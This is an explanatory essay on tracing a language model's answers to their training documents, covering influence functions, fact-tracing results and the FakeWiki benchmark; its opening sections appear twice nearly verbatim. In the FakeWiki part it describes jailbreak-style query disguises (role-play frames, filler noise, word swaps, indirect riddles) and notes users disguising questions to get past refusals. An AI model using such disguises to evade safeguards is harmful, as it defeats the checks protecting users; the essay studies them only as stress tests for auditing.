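# Tracing a language model's answer to its source document when the question is disguised

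## What it means for an answer to come from a document

Training data attribution is the attempt to trace something a language model wrote back to the texts it learned from. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers train it to do this on a very large body of text, which gives it both its facts and its fluency. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model's parameters, but leaves no record of which document contributed what.

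Suppose someone writes an encyclopedia-style article about the fictional Ostrel Bridge and mentions in the third paragraph that Maren Tolk designed it. A company then trains a model on a few thousand articles, including this one. When a user asks "Who designed the Ostrel Bridge?", the model answers "Maren Tolk". An auditor can easily find the source because the bridge's name appears in both the question and the article. A second user then tells the model to speak as a retired harbour master and recall whose drawings first let the carts cross without a ferry. The model replies "Tolk". The auditor now has to find the same article from a surname and a question that doesn't mention a bridge.

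The model under audit is the target model, and the few thousand articles are the candidate corpus.

### Support, influence and resemblance

"The answer came from this article" can mean several things, and most of the confusion in this field comes from mixing them up. A document *supports* an answer if it states the fact the answer gives. A document *influences* an answer if training without it would have changed the answer. And a document *resembles* an answer if the two share words or topic, whether or not the document states the fact. Any of these can hold without the others:

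| Document | Supports "Maren Tolk"? | Influences it? | Resembles it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original article, used in training | yes | yes, if nothing else taught the fact | yes |
| A paraphrase of the article, written after training ended | yes | no | yes |
| A cookery column, used in training, whose author mentions in brackets that her aunt Maren Tolk drew the plans for the Ostrel Bridge | yes | possibly | barely |
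| A copy of the article without the designer's name, kept out of training | no | no | strongly |
| A training text about other engineers called Tolk | no | possibly | a little |

The paraphrase is difficult for an auditor because it contains the fact, and nothing in its text shows that the model never saw it. The copy without the name creates the opposite problem, since any search for similar text will rank it near the top. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) call such copies anti-documents in *DataDignity* and deliberately include them in their corpus.

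A passage can influence an answer without supporting it, and Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found many such cases in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model of 8 billion parameters and ranked all 365 million training passages by estimated influence on its factual answers. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the answer that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was the biography of a Californian professor whose first name is Alemayehu. They think such texts strengthen general expectations about names and types of fact, which the model falls back on when it has little information about the particular person. In the Munich case, they also suspect that the model learned early on that Munich is in Germany,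 so the passages that taught it this show little influence by the end of training. Some of the top passages were noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit.

Strict influence also has a problem when many documents state the same fact. If forty articles name Tolk as the designer, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. By the definition, no single article influences the answer, although the model clearly learned it from them together. The better known a fact is, the harder it is to identify one document that caused the answer.

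It can also be unclear whether a text supports an answer. A text that says Barack Obama was born in Honolulu supports the answer "Hawaii" only for a reader who knows that Honolulu is in Hawaii. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related task, tracing sentences to a supplied set of texts rather than to training data. It sorts the ways a sentence can derive from its source into quotation, compression, inference and a category for other cases, such as negation. Only quotation guarantees that the sentence keeps the source's wording.

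### What there is to compare

A model processes text as *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. "Ostrel", for example, might become "Ost" and "rel". Each token passes through a stack of *layers*, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, often a few thousand long, called the token's *hidden state*. In the early layers, the hidden state mostly reflects the token itself. In later layers it also reflects the surrounding text, so "bridge" has a different hidden state in an article on rivers than in one on dentistry. Researchers usually average the hidden states of a document's tokens to get one list for the whole document.

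A *text embedding* is also a list of numbers, but it comes from an encoder, a separate program trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The encoder has no access to the target model, so its list for the bridge article would be the same whichever model answered the question.

The usual way to compare two lists is *cosine similarity*, the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, the square root of 9 + 16. Their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, so they point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the sum is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is zero. Only direction matters, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point the same way, have a similarity of 1.

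During training, the *loss* measures how badly the model predicted the next token. If the next token after "Maren Tolk designed the Ostrel" is "Bridge" and the model gives it a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. The *gradient* of the loss has one number for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. A training step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

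A gradient is a list of numbers, so cosine similarity works on it too. If the gradient on the bridge article points the same way as the gradient on the question with its answer, a training step on the article also makes the answer more likely. Most tracing methods that go beyond counting shared words turn the answer into one list and each document into another, then compare the two. They differ in where the lists come from.

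### The task

In provenance retrieval, a method takes a question q, the target model's answer r and a candidate corpus of documents D₁, …, D_N. It gives each document a score φ(r, q, D_j), sorts the corpus by score and returns the first few. Li and colleagues want the list to be short because a person will read it, and they count a document as correct if it supports the answer.

Two measures of success come up repeatedly. Recall@10 is the share of answers for which a valid source is among the first ten documents. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all answers, of 1 divided by the position of the first valid source (1 for first place, 0.25 for fourth).

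If the true source is missing from the auditor's corpus, some other document still ranks first and looks just as credible. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is evidence of support within the candidate corpus, not proof that the document caused the answer.

### From influence estimates to fact tracing

The field began with influence. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining without each example in turn would settle it, at an absurd cost. They borrowed a shortcut from statistics: work out what happens if the example z counts for slightly more in training, and extrapolate to its removal. The effect on the loss for a test case z′ is

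I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the two ∇L terms are the gradients on the test case and on the training example. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the overall loss curves around the trained parameters, and so how strongly the rest of the data resists a change. A negative value means that z helped. (Signs vary between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) a positive score marks an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence.)

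On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the results of actual retraining. Many training images of a 7 made the model worse at recognising a new 7, although pixel overlap would have predicted that all of them helped. This was an early demonstration that resemblance is a poor stand-in for influence. The mathematics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it, and neither assumption holds for large neural networks. Koh and Liang had evidence that the estimates stay informative when those assumptions fail, but they tested models far smaller than today's language models.

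Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) brought the question to language models in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They used the name fact tracing for the task of identifying which training examples taught a model to assert a given fact. To know the correct examples in advance, they picked facts that a pretrained model failed to complete, trained it further on sentences stating them, and kept the facts it then got right. They compared gradient similarity (in a form that drops the Hessian to reduce computation), hidden-state similarity, and BM25, a decades-old search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

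BM25 still did best on real facts from Wikipedia, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776, against 0.643 for hidden states at their best and 0.624 for gradients. Adding the gradient and hidden-state scores gave 0.677. BM25 did better partly because of saturation: when a model has already half learned a fact, further training on it produces almost no gradient to detect. The other reason was that the queries and the source sentences shared the same names.

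So the team built a second test from made-up facts about 5,000 numbered entities, each with four spellings ("4-entity", "IV-entity" and so on), and paraphrased the relations between them. The ranking reversed on this test, with gradients scoring 1.000, hidden states 0.996 and BM25 0.877.

That reversal is the first hint that a model's internals might contain a trace of the source document even when the wording doesn't, but I would not rely on it heavily.

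## What it means for an answer to come from a document

Training data attribution means trying to trace something a language model wrote back to the texts it learned from. A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers train it to make these predictions on a very large body of text, which gives it both its fluency and its facts. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, the model's parameters, but keeps no record of which document contributed what.

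Suppose someone writes an encyclopedia-style article about the fictional Ostrel Bridge and mentions in the third paragraph that Maren Tolk designed it. A company trains a model on a few thousand articles, including this one. When a user asks "Who designed the Ostrel Bridge?", the model answers "Maren Tolk". An auditor can easily find the source because the bridge's name appears in both the question and the article. Then a second user tells the model to speak as a retired harbour master and recall whose drawings first let the carts cross without a ferry. The model replies "Tolk". The auditor now has to find the same article from a question that never mentions a bridge and an answer that gives only a surname.

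The model under audit is the target model, and the few thousand articles are the candidate corpus.

### Support, influence and resemblance

"The answer came from this article" can mean several things, and it pays to keep them apart. A document *supports* an answer if it states the fact the answer gives. A document *influences* an answer if training without it would have changed the answer. And a document *resembles* an answer if the two share words or topic, whether or not the document states the fact. Each can hold without the others:

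| Document | Supports "Maren Tolk"? | Influences it? | Resembles it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original article, part of the training data | yes | yes, if nothing else taught the fact | yes |
| A paraphrase of the article, new since training ended | yes | no | yes |
| A cookery column in the training data whose author mentions in brackets that her aunt Maren Tolk drew the plans for the Ostrel Bridge | yes | possibly | barely |
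| A copy of the article without the designer's name, absent from the training data | no | no | strongly |
| A training text about other engineers called Tolk | no | possibly | a little |

The paraphrase is difficult for an auditor because it contains the fact, and nothing in its text shows that the model never saw it. The copy without the name poses the opposite problem, because any search for similar text will rank it near the top. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) call such copies anti-documents and deliberately include them in their corpus.

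In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found many passages that may influence a model's answer without supporting it. They trained a model of 8 billion parameters and then ranked all 365 million training passages by estimated influence on its factual answers. For the answer that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a record listing for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the answer that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was the biography of a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. They think such texts strengthen the model's general expectations about names and types of fact, which it falls back on when it has learned little about the particular person. In the Munich case, they also suspect that the model learned early that Munich is in Germany,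 so the passages that taught it this show little influence by the end of training. Some of the top passages were noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked first for the answer that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

Strict influence also has a problem when many documents state the same fact. If forty articles name Tolk as the designer, removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. By the definition, no single article influences the answer, even though together they taught the model the answer. The better known a fact is, the less clearly its cause can be traced to one document.

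It can also be unclear whether a text supports an answer. A text that says Barack Obama was born in Honolulu supports the answer "Hawaii" only for a reader who knows that Honolulu is in Hawaii. *TROVE* (Zhu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related task, in which the tracer already has the source texts and training data plays no part. It classifies the ways a sentence can derive from its source as quotation, compression or inference, with a remainder class for cases like negation. Of these, only quotation guarantees that the sentence keeps the source's wording.

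### What there is to compare

A model reads text as *tokens*, which are short words or fragments of longer ones; "Ostrel" might become "Ost" and "rel". Each token passes through a series of *layers*, and at each layer the model computes a list of numbers for it, often a few thousand long, called the token's *hidden state*. The hidden state mostly reflects the token itself in early layers and more of the surrounding text in later ones, so "bridge" ends up with different lists in an article on rivers and an article on dentistry. To get one list for a whole document, researchers often average the hidden states of its tokens.

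A *text embedding* is also a list of numbers, but it comes from a separate program, an encoder, trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The encoder has no access to the target model, so its list for the bridge article would be the same whichever model answered the question, or if none did.

The usual way to compare two lists is *cosine similarity*, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each list has length 5 (the square root of 9 + 16), so the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the lists point in almost the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is zero. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, the maximum.

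The remaining two ideas come from training. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicted the next token. If the model assigns "Tolk" a probability of 0.25 after "The designer of the Ostrel Bridge was Maren", the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, about 1.39; at a probability of 0.9 it is about 0.11. The *gradient* of the loss contains one number for every parameter, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. A training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

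A gradient is also a list of numbers, so we can use cosine similarity to compare the gradient on the bridge article with the gradient on the question and its answer. If the two gradients point the same way, a small training step on the article also makes the answer more likely. Many tracing methods similarly turn the answer into one list and each document into another, then compare the two. They differ in where the lists come from.

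### The task

Let q be the question, r the target model's answer, and D₁, …, D_N the documents in the candidate corpus. In provenance retrieval, a method gives each document a score φ(r, q, D_j), sorts the corpus by score and returns the first few. Li and colleagues want the list to contain documents that support the answer, and to be short because a person will read it.

There are two common measures of success. Recall@10 is the share of answers for which a valid source is among the first ten documents. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all answers, of 1 divided by the position of the first valid source (1 for first place, 0.25 for fourth).

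A ranking always puts some document first, even when the true source is missing from the auditor's corpus, and that document looks just as credible as the true source would. Li and colleagues warn against reading a high rank as proof that a document caused an answer. They treat it only as evidence of support within the candidate corpus.

### From influence estimates to fact tracing

The field began with influence. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a model's predictions would change if one training example had been missing. Retraining without each example in turn would settle it, at an absurd cost. They borrowed a shortcut from statistics: work out what happens if the example z counts for slightly more in training, and extrapolate to its removal. The effect on the loss for a test case z′ is

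I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the two ∇L terms are the gradients on the test case and on the training example. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the overall loss curves around the trained parameters, and so how strongly the rest of the data resists a change. A negative value means that z helped. (Signs vary between papers. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) a positive score marks an example whose removal should lower the model's confidence.)

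On a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted changes closely matched the results of actual retraining. The experiment also showed early on that resemblance is a poor measure of influence. Many training images of a 7 made the model worse at recognising a new 7, although judging by pixel overlap, all of them should have helped. The mathematics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it, and neither is true of large neural networks. Koh and Liang found evidence that the estimates stay informative when those assumptions fail, but on models far smaller than today's language models.

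In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) brought the question to language models. Fact tracing, as they named it, means finding which training examples taught the model to assert a given fact. To know the correct examples in advance, they picked facts that a pretrained model failed to complete, trained it further on sentences stating them, and kept the facts it then got right. They compared gradient similarity (in a form that drops the Hessian to reduce computation), hidden-state similarity, and BM25, a decades-old search formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

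BM25 still performed best on real facts from Wikipedia, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.776, against 0.643 for hidden states at their best and 0.624 for gradients. Adding the gradient and hidden-state scores gave 0.677. The team suspected two causes. One was saturation, where further training on a fact the model has already half learned leaves almost no gradient to detect. The other was shared wording, since the queries and the source sentences used the same names.

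A second test therefore used made-up facts about 5,000 numbered entities, giving each entity four spellings ("4-entity", "IV-entity" and so on) and paraphrasing the relations between them. The ranking reversed, with gradients scoring 1.000, hidden states 0.996 and BM25 0.877.

That reversal is weak early evidence that a model's internals keep a trace of the source when the wording offers fewer clues. The gradient and hidden-state methods ranked only a preselected pool that always contained every correct document, so their scores are upper limits, while BM25's are exact. A small pool can greatly inflate a method's score. When Chang and colleagues reran the gradient method of *TRAK* (2023), it scored 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per question and 0.001 against 19.6 million sentences. Also, on the real facts, hidden-state similarity worked best at the model's lowest layer, before the model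 has mixed in any context. Akyürek and colleagues took this to mean that much of its success came from word matching.

The benchmark's scoring does not match the task. *TRAK* describes fact tracing as finding the examples that cause a model to generate a fact (influence), but the benchmark gives credit for retrieving texts that express the fact (support).

Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts to measure separately whether a retrieved passage states a fact and whether it influences the model's answer. BM25 scored 0.687 at finding passages that state the fact, while their own gradient method, TrackStar, scored 0.338. They then gave the model one extra training step on each retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. TrackStar's passages raised it by 2.11% on average and BM25's by 0.83%. In a smaller corpus of Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to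 state the fact raised it by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for those TrackStar retrieved. This test only approximates influence, because taking one extra step at the end of training is not the same as removing a passage from the start. Still, the gap between the methods is wide, and their ranking reverses between the two measures. TrackStar's passages did state the fact more often as the models grew and trained for longer.

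It is still unclear whether word search or gradient-based methods work better. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that BM25, a word-search method, beats gradient-based influence methods on some benchmarks and does worse on others, and that the benchmarks differ in too many ways to show why.

### Who asks, and in what words

Li and colleagues list copyright audits, misinformation forensics, safety debugging, dataset curation and checking whether an attempt to remove data worked as uses. These uses have different requirements. A publisher who suspects copying, for example, can start from the wording. *OLMoTrace* (2025) presents a system that finds verbatim matches between a model's output and its full training data of several trillion tokens, in real time. That works for a copied paragraph but is little help with "Tolk".

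Somebody investigating a false claim wants a document that supports it, meaning one that states it, but there may not be one. Chang and colleagues looked at 1,592 questions their model got wrong. The top passages included one that stated the model's answer for only 28.5% of these questions, and many of those answers were correct in another sense. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key called him a comedian. Most of the other errors looked like guesses from partial information.

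A data-removal audit tests influence, which here means whether the model stops giving the answer once the document is removed. Support also matters, because the model can learn the fact from any other training text that states it. An auditor who finds the bridge article but misses the cookery column may see the retrained model still answer "Maren Tolk".

In all of these cases the auditor starts from what the user typed. Research queries have tended to be worded like the source. Chang and colleagues, for example, prompt their model with lines such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", which is close to how an encyclopedia would put it. Users, however, half remember names, put a question inside a story, paste it below three paragraphs of something else, or disguise it deliberately to get past a model's refusals. The answer may be only two words long, and the fact behind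 it may take up one clause of a 500-word article. Testing a tracing method under these conditions requires documents that are certain to be the source and questions that hide the connection. Li and colleagues built the FakeWiki benchmark for this purpose.

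## A test with known sources and disguised questions

FakeWiki contains 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about made-up people, places, artefacts, events, organisations and technical concepts. No other texts describe them, so Li and colleagues know in advance which documents a tracing method should find.

### The articles and their variants

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 wrote the articles, under instructions to use a formal tone, keep invented details consistent and keep each article to 500 words or fewer. Li and colleagues then removed near-duplicates, using a Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.85. Jaccard similarity is the number of short word sequences two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two articles with 100 sequences each would have to share 92 to reach the threshold (92 / 108 ≈ 0.85), so the filter lets through two bridge articles that tell much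 the same story in different words.

A second filter is meant to remove articles about real subjects. A language model is given each title and answers yes or no to whether such a thing exists. If it answers yes, the article is removed. Passing this filter doesn't establish that a model needs the article to answer questions about it. For example, if the article mentions that the Ostrel Bridge replaced a ferry, a model asked what the bridge replaced could guess "a ferry" without having read the article.

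Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, built a similar corpus of invented events and tested whether the questions could be answered by guessing. They gave GPT-4o each question with and without the document, and their multiple-choice tests used only the questions it could not answer without the document. Li and colleagues describe no such check. When a target model guesses correctly, the article supports the answer but did not influence it, and FakeWiki still labels the article as the source.

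Each article has five questions of at most 20 words, with answers of at most five words. For the bridge article, the questions might be who designed it (Maren Tolk), which river it crosses (the Sarn), when it opened (1794), what it was made of (larch) and what it replaced (a ferry). The corpus has 17,685 questions in total.

Li and colleagues then had a language model write three kinds of variant for each article. In the case of the bridge, they might look like this:

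| Document | What it might contain | Valid source? |
|---|---|---|
| Original article | "Maren Tolk designed the Ostrel Bridge, a larch span over the Sarn that opened in 1794." | yes |
| Paraphrase | "Carts have crossed the Sarn at Ostrel since 1794 on a larch bridge, the work of Maren Tolk." | yes |
| Retro-generated document | An article on a fictional school of pastry, with a footnote about a founder's aunt, M. Tolk, "who drew Ostrel its way over the water" | yes |
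| Anti-document, facts deleted | "The Ostrel Bridge is a span that carries carts over a river." | no |
| Anti-document, facts changed | "Jorun Vell designed the Ostrel Bridge, a stone span over the Merrow that opened in 1851." | no |

The retro-generated document is so called because the generator works backwards: it is given the five questions and answers but not the article. It has to invent an unrelated topic and hide the meaning of each answer once, in an inconspicuous place such as a footnote, a caption or brackets. It can use a synonym or a mild pun so that a simple keyword search won't find the answer.

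These instructions tell the generator to hide the answer and not to mention the question, so an article could arguably comply without supporting the answer. For example, a pastry article that thanks "M. Tolk" for a recipe but doesn't mention a bridge wouldn't support the answer that Tolk designed one. FakeWiki would still count it as a valid source.

To make an anti-document, the generator keeps the topic's name but deletes or changes as little of the original as possible until the article no longer answers any of the five questions correctly. Li and colleagues don't describe any test of whether the edits succeeded or whether the paraphrases kept every fact. They also don't say how many variants of each kind an article has.

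### Five ways of asking

The Clean query condition uses the plain question. The other four disguise the question with techniques from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to answer something it would normally refuse. The questions in this test are harmless.

| Query condition | The bridge question | What remains of the original wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Who designed the Ostrel Bridge? | all of it |
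| RolePlay | A museum curator writes to ask: Who designed the Ostrel Bridge? | all of it, inside a frame |
| NoiseInjection | The fog weighed its options and settled on Tuesday. Incidentally, who designed the Ostrel Bridge? | all of it, after filler |
| Obfuscate | Who watered the Ostrel Lantern? | the grammar and perhaps the name; a separate list records that "watered" means "designed" and "Lantern" means "Bridge" |
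| Indirect | A ferryman's boat lies idle now that carts roll dry over the Sarn. Whose drawing board should he curse? | possibly nothing |

RolePlay and NoiseInjection are mild disguises because they keep the question word for word, including the rare name that points to the article. RolePlay picks a role, such as historian or journalist, from a fixed list and adds a line with that role before the question. The harbour master's question about whose drawings let the carts cross without a ferry is closer to Indirect than to RolePlay, because it never names the bridge.

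Obfuscate replaces at least half of the important nouns, verbs and adjectives with unrelated words and records each swap. Li and colleagues call this synonym substitution in one place, but synonyms would disguise the question much less than their instructions do. They don't say whether the target model receives the list of swaps. If it does, it only has to decode the question before answering. Otherwise, it has to infer that "Who watered the Ostrel Lantern?" is about the designer of a bridge, and if the swaps also removed "Ostrel", nothing connects the question to the article.

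For several models, answer-only search finds the source far more often under Obfuscate than under Clean. Their answers under Obfuscate must therefore contain more of the article's wording, which would be odd if the models had seen only scrambled questions. Names that survived the scrambling could explain part of the difference, though.

Indirect questions are the hardest to interpret. A language model rewrites the whole question in a random style, such as a legal analysis or a satire, and may turn it into a riddle or a dialogue. The rewrite should keep the underlying question, but Li and colleagues report no check that it still has a single answer. Many ferrymen have lost their trade to a bridge, so a model that fails to answer "Tolk" to the ferryman's question may have learned the fact but had no way to tell which bridge the question meant.

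Li and colleagues are also slightly unclear about which question the tracing method receives. They write that it gets the answer and, optionally, the original question. If "original" meant undisguised, a disguise could affect tracing only by changing the model's answer. But under Obfuscate, searching with both the question and the answer gets much worse, even for models whose answers alone become easier to trace. The search therefore probably used the disguised question.

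The five query conditions are stress tests, and Li and colleagues don't claim that these conditions cover the ways people write prompts. They suggest more natural rewordings, conversations over several turns and combinations of disguises as future work.

### Exposure

The FakeWiki articles are invented, so they aren't in a model's original training data. The target models therefore need extra training on them, called exposure, before an answer can be traced to its source. Li and colleagues used nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further: four from Meta's Llama family, three from Alibaba's Qwen family, TinyLlama and Mistral-7B. The models had between about 1 and 8 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues then trained each one on the FakeWiki text for three epochs, or complete passes, with the usual task of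 predicting the next token.

The exposure text includes the articles and their variants but not the questions, the reference answers or the disguised queries, so the models can't have memorised an answer as a reply to its question. The retro-generated documents are a partial exception, since their generator worked from the questions and answers. The abstract that Li and colleagues posted on Microsoft's website doesn't mention the exposure, so someone who read only that could mistake FakeWiki for a search test on documents the models had never seen.

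Three passes don't guarantee that a model can recall a fact. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Jiang and colleagues (2024) on a 70-billion-parameter model, nearly nine times the size of the largest in FakeWiki. After further training on Wikipedia-style documents with elaborate augmentation, the model recalled 62.7% of the facts.

The paraphrases should help. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models trained on varied restatements, question-answer pairs and implications of a fact did better than models trained on one repeated sentence when a question required applying the fact or combining it with others. Recall prompts and paraphrases helped even without worked applications. Kirchenbauer and colleagues likewise saw the smallest gains in question answering from training on structured lists of facts, and larger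 gains from varied documents.

Li and colleagues, however, mention no ordinary text in the exposure mix. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept fiction to 5% of each training batch and filled the rest with web text. When they tried 50% and 100%, the models appeared to memorise passages word for word and never went through a phase of learning the facts in a more general form. Three epochs may be too few for such memorisation. Still, a model that can recite the sentence about Tolk may not be able to answer a ferryman's riddle about her.

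Exposure also makes tracing easier than it would be in practice, because the model has just been trained on a few thousand short articles, several times, in one concentrated run. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, had to search 365 million passages.

The target models train on the whole corpus, but the tracing methods train on only part of it. Li and colleagues give each article an identifier, which its variants share, and split the identifiers 80/20. This leaves about 2,830 articles for training a tracing method and about 707, with some 3,500 questions, for testing it. Splitting by identifier prevents a method from training on a paraphrase of the bridge article and then being tested on the original. At test time, the method must still rank the full candidate corpus.

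### Recall@k and its chance level

Recall@k is the same measure as Recall@10, but with the cut-off at k documents instead of ten. Suppose four test answers have their first valid sources at positions 1, 4, 12 and 300. Recall@1 is then 25%, and Recall@5 and Recall@10 are both 50%. Li and colleagues use Recall@10 as their main measure and also report Recall@1 and Recall@5.

Recall here is the share of questions for which a method ranks at least one relevant document in the top ten, whereas most of the search literature defines it as the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. For the bridge question, a method that ranks the original article in the top ten scores a hit even if it ranks the pastry article last. A method could reach 100% without ever finding a retro-generated document, so a high score is no evidence that it can find a fact in an unrelated text.

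To judge a score one also needs to know what blind luck would give. Li and colleagues don't state the size of the candidate corpus, so this takes an assumption. With one paraphrase, one retro-generated document and one anti-document per article, there are 4 × 3,537 = 14,148 candidates, of which three are valid for any given answer. If the order is random, the chance that at least one of the three lands in the top ten is

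1 − (14,145/14,148) × (14,144/14,147) × … × (14,136/14,139) ≈ 10 × 3 / 14,148 ≈ 0.21%

Chance recall@1 would be about 0.02%. The assumed number of variants has little effect, because extra variants add both valid sources and wrong candidates. With three variants of each kind, seven of 35,370 documents would be valid and chance recall@10 would be 0.20%. It would rise to about 1.1% only if the method ranked just the held-out fifth of the corpus.

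MinHash, one of the search baselines, offers a rough check. It estimates word overlap, and answers this short contain almost nothing to match, so its ranking should be close to random. Li and colleagues report 90 Recall@10 values for it (two forms of the search, nine models, five query conditions), all between 0.0 and 0.5%, with an average of 0.22%.

That agrees with the estimate, perhaps more closely than it should. The values average about 0.33% for five of the models and 0.09% for the other four (Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B). The candidate list or the scoring may have differed between the two groups. Chance is well below 1% in both groups, so a method that scores 12% under Indirect is doing much better than chance.

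### How Recall@10 treats the anti-documents

Anti-documents are meant to separate methods that detect the fact from methods that only detect the topic, but Recall@10 measures this difference poorly. A method that only recognises articles about the Ostrel Bridge can't distinguish the original, the paraphrase and the anti-document, so it ranks all three at the top in random order. A valid source comes first two times out of three, which gives a Recall@1 of 67%. But Recall@10 is 100%, because the anti-document takes up only one of the ten places. Recall@10 would still be 100% if the anti-document always came first, and would fall only if ten anti-documents about the bridge ranked above both valid sources.

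A more direct measure would be how often the original outranks its own anti-document. A method that only matches topics would rank the original higher half the time, and a method that detects the fact would do so more often. Li and colleagues don't report this comparison, though their Recall@1 figures give some of the same information.

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) made a similar comparison for programs that search by text embedding. Both documents in each pair opened with a sentence that named the subject, but only one of those sentences also gave the answer. Neutral sentences filled the rest of each document. Contriever, also a FakeWiki baseline, tended to score the document without the answer higher. Recall@10 on FakeWiki could completely hide this kind of failure.

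Deleting a fact and changing it may also be different tests. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared passages that were identical except for the answer. Across eight embedding-based search programs, including Contriever, passages tended to score higher when the program itself rated their answer as more likely. So an anti-document that replaces Maren Tolk with a more familiar name could outrank the original for reasons unrelated to the bridge. The effect may well be smaller when both names are invented, because the study's passages concerned real facts, where one answer is often much better known than the other. Li and colleagues don't say how many of their anti-documents delete facts and how many change them.

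### Whether the models read the anti-documents

Whether the exposure text included the anti-documents matters a good deal. Li and colleagues never say so directly, but their description suggests that it did. The exposure text contains the articles and "constructed variants", and anti-documents are one of the three families of variant. Li and colleagues also define the candidate corpus, which includes the anti-documents, as one that continued training has injected into the model.

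If so, the models learned from texts that contradict each other. The original and the paraphrase name Tolk, while an anti-document with changed facts names Vell. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), a model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 when half the texts state it, and divide the other 0.5 among the false answers. By the same logic, two texts naming Tolk and one naming Vell would lead it to give Tolk 2/3 and Vell 1/3. If the bridge were real, other knowledge might make the model favor the true answer, but nothing else in its training is relevant to the Ostrel Bridge.

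Now suppose the model answers "Jorun Vell". The anti-document states that answer, and the model very probably learned it there, so the anti-document is the source in both senses, support and influence. But FakeWiki never counts an anti-document as correct. It counts the original article as correct, even though that article contradicts the answer. A perfect tracing method would therefore get no credit for ranking the anti-document first.

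The conflict could also disturb the hidden states. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four small models further on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one detail, such as their university. They compared these models with versions trained on only one biography per person. In both versions of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, next-token predictions became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, they became even more certain in the version without conflicts but less certain in the other, as the competing answer gained probability. The pattern was similar in the other three models, including Llama-3.2-1B, which comes from the same release as a FakeWiki target model.

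Both methods that Li and colleagues propose use the final layer, where such a conflict would be most visible. It is hard to predict how much the conflict would affect them, because Pham and colleagues looked only at the position where the model is about to name the university, and averaging hidden states over a whole document would dilute the effect.

Leaving the anti-documents out of exposure would avoid the contradictions, but the models would then have been exposed to every valid source and none of the anti-documents. A method that uses the model's internals might tell an original from its anti-document by detecting which text the model was exposed to, not which one contains the fact.

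## Why searching by words or by meaning fails

Searching the corpus text is the obvious first step because it needs no access to the target model. An auditor looks for documents that resemble the model's answer, or the question and answer together if that helps. Li and colleagues ran eleven searches of this kind on FakeWiki as baselines for their own methods.

### The eleven searches

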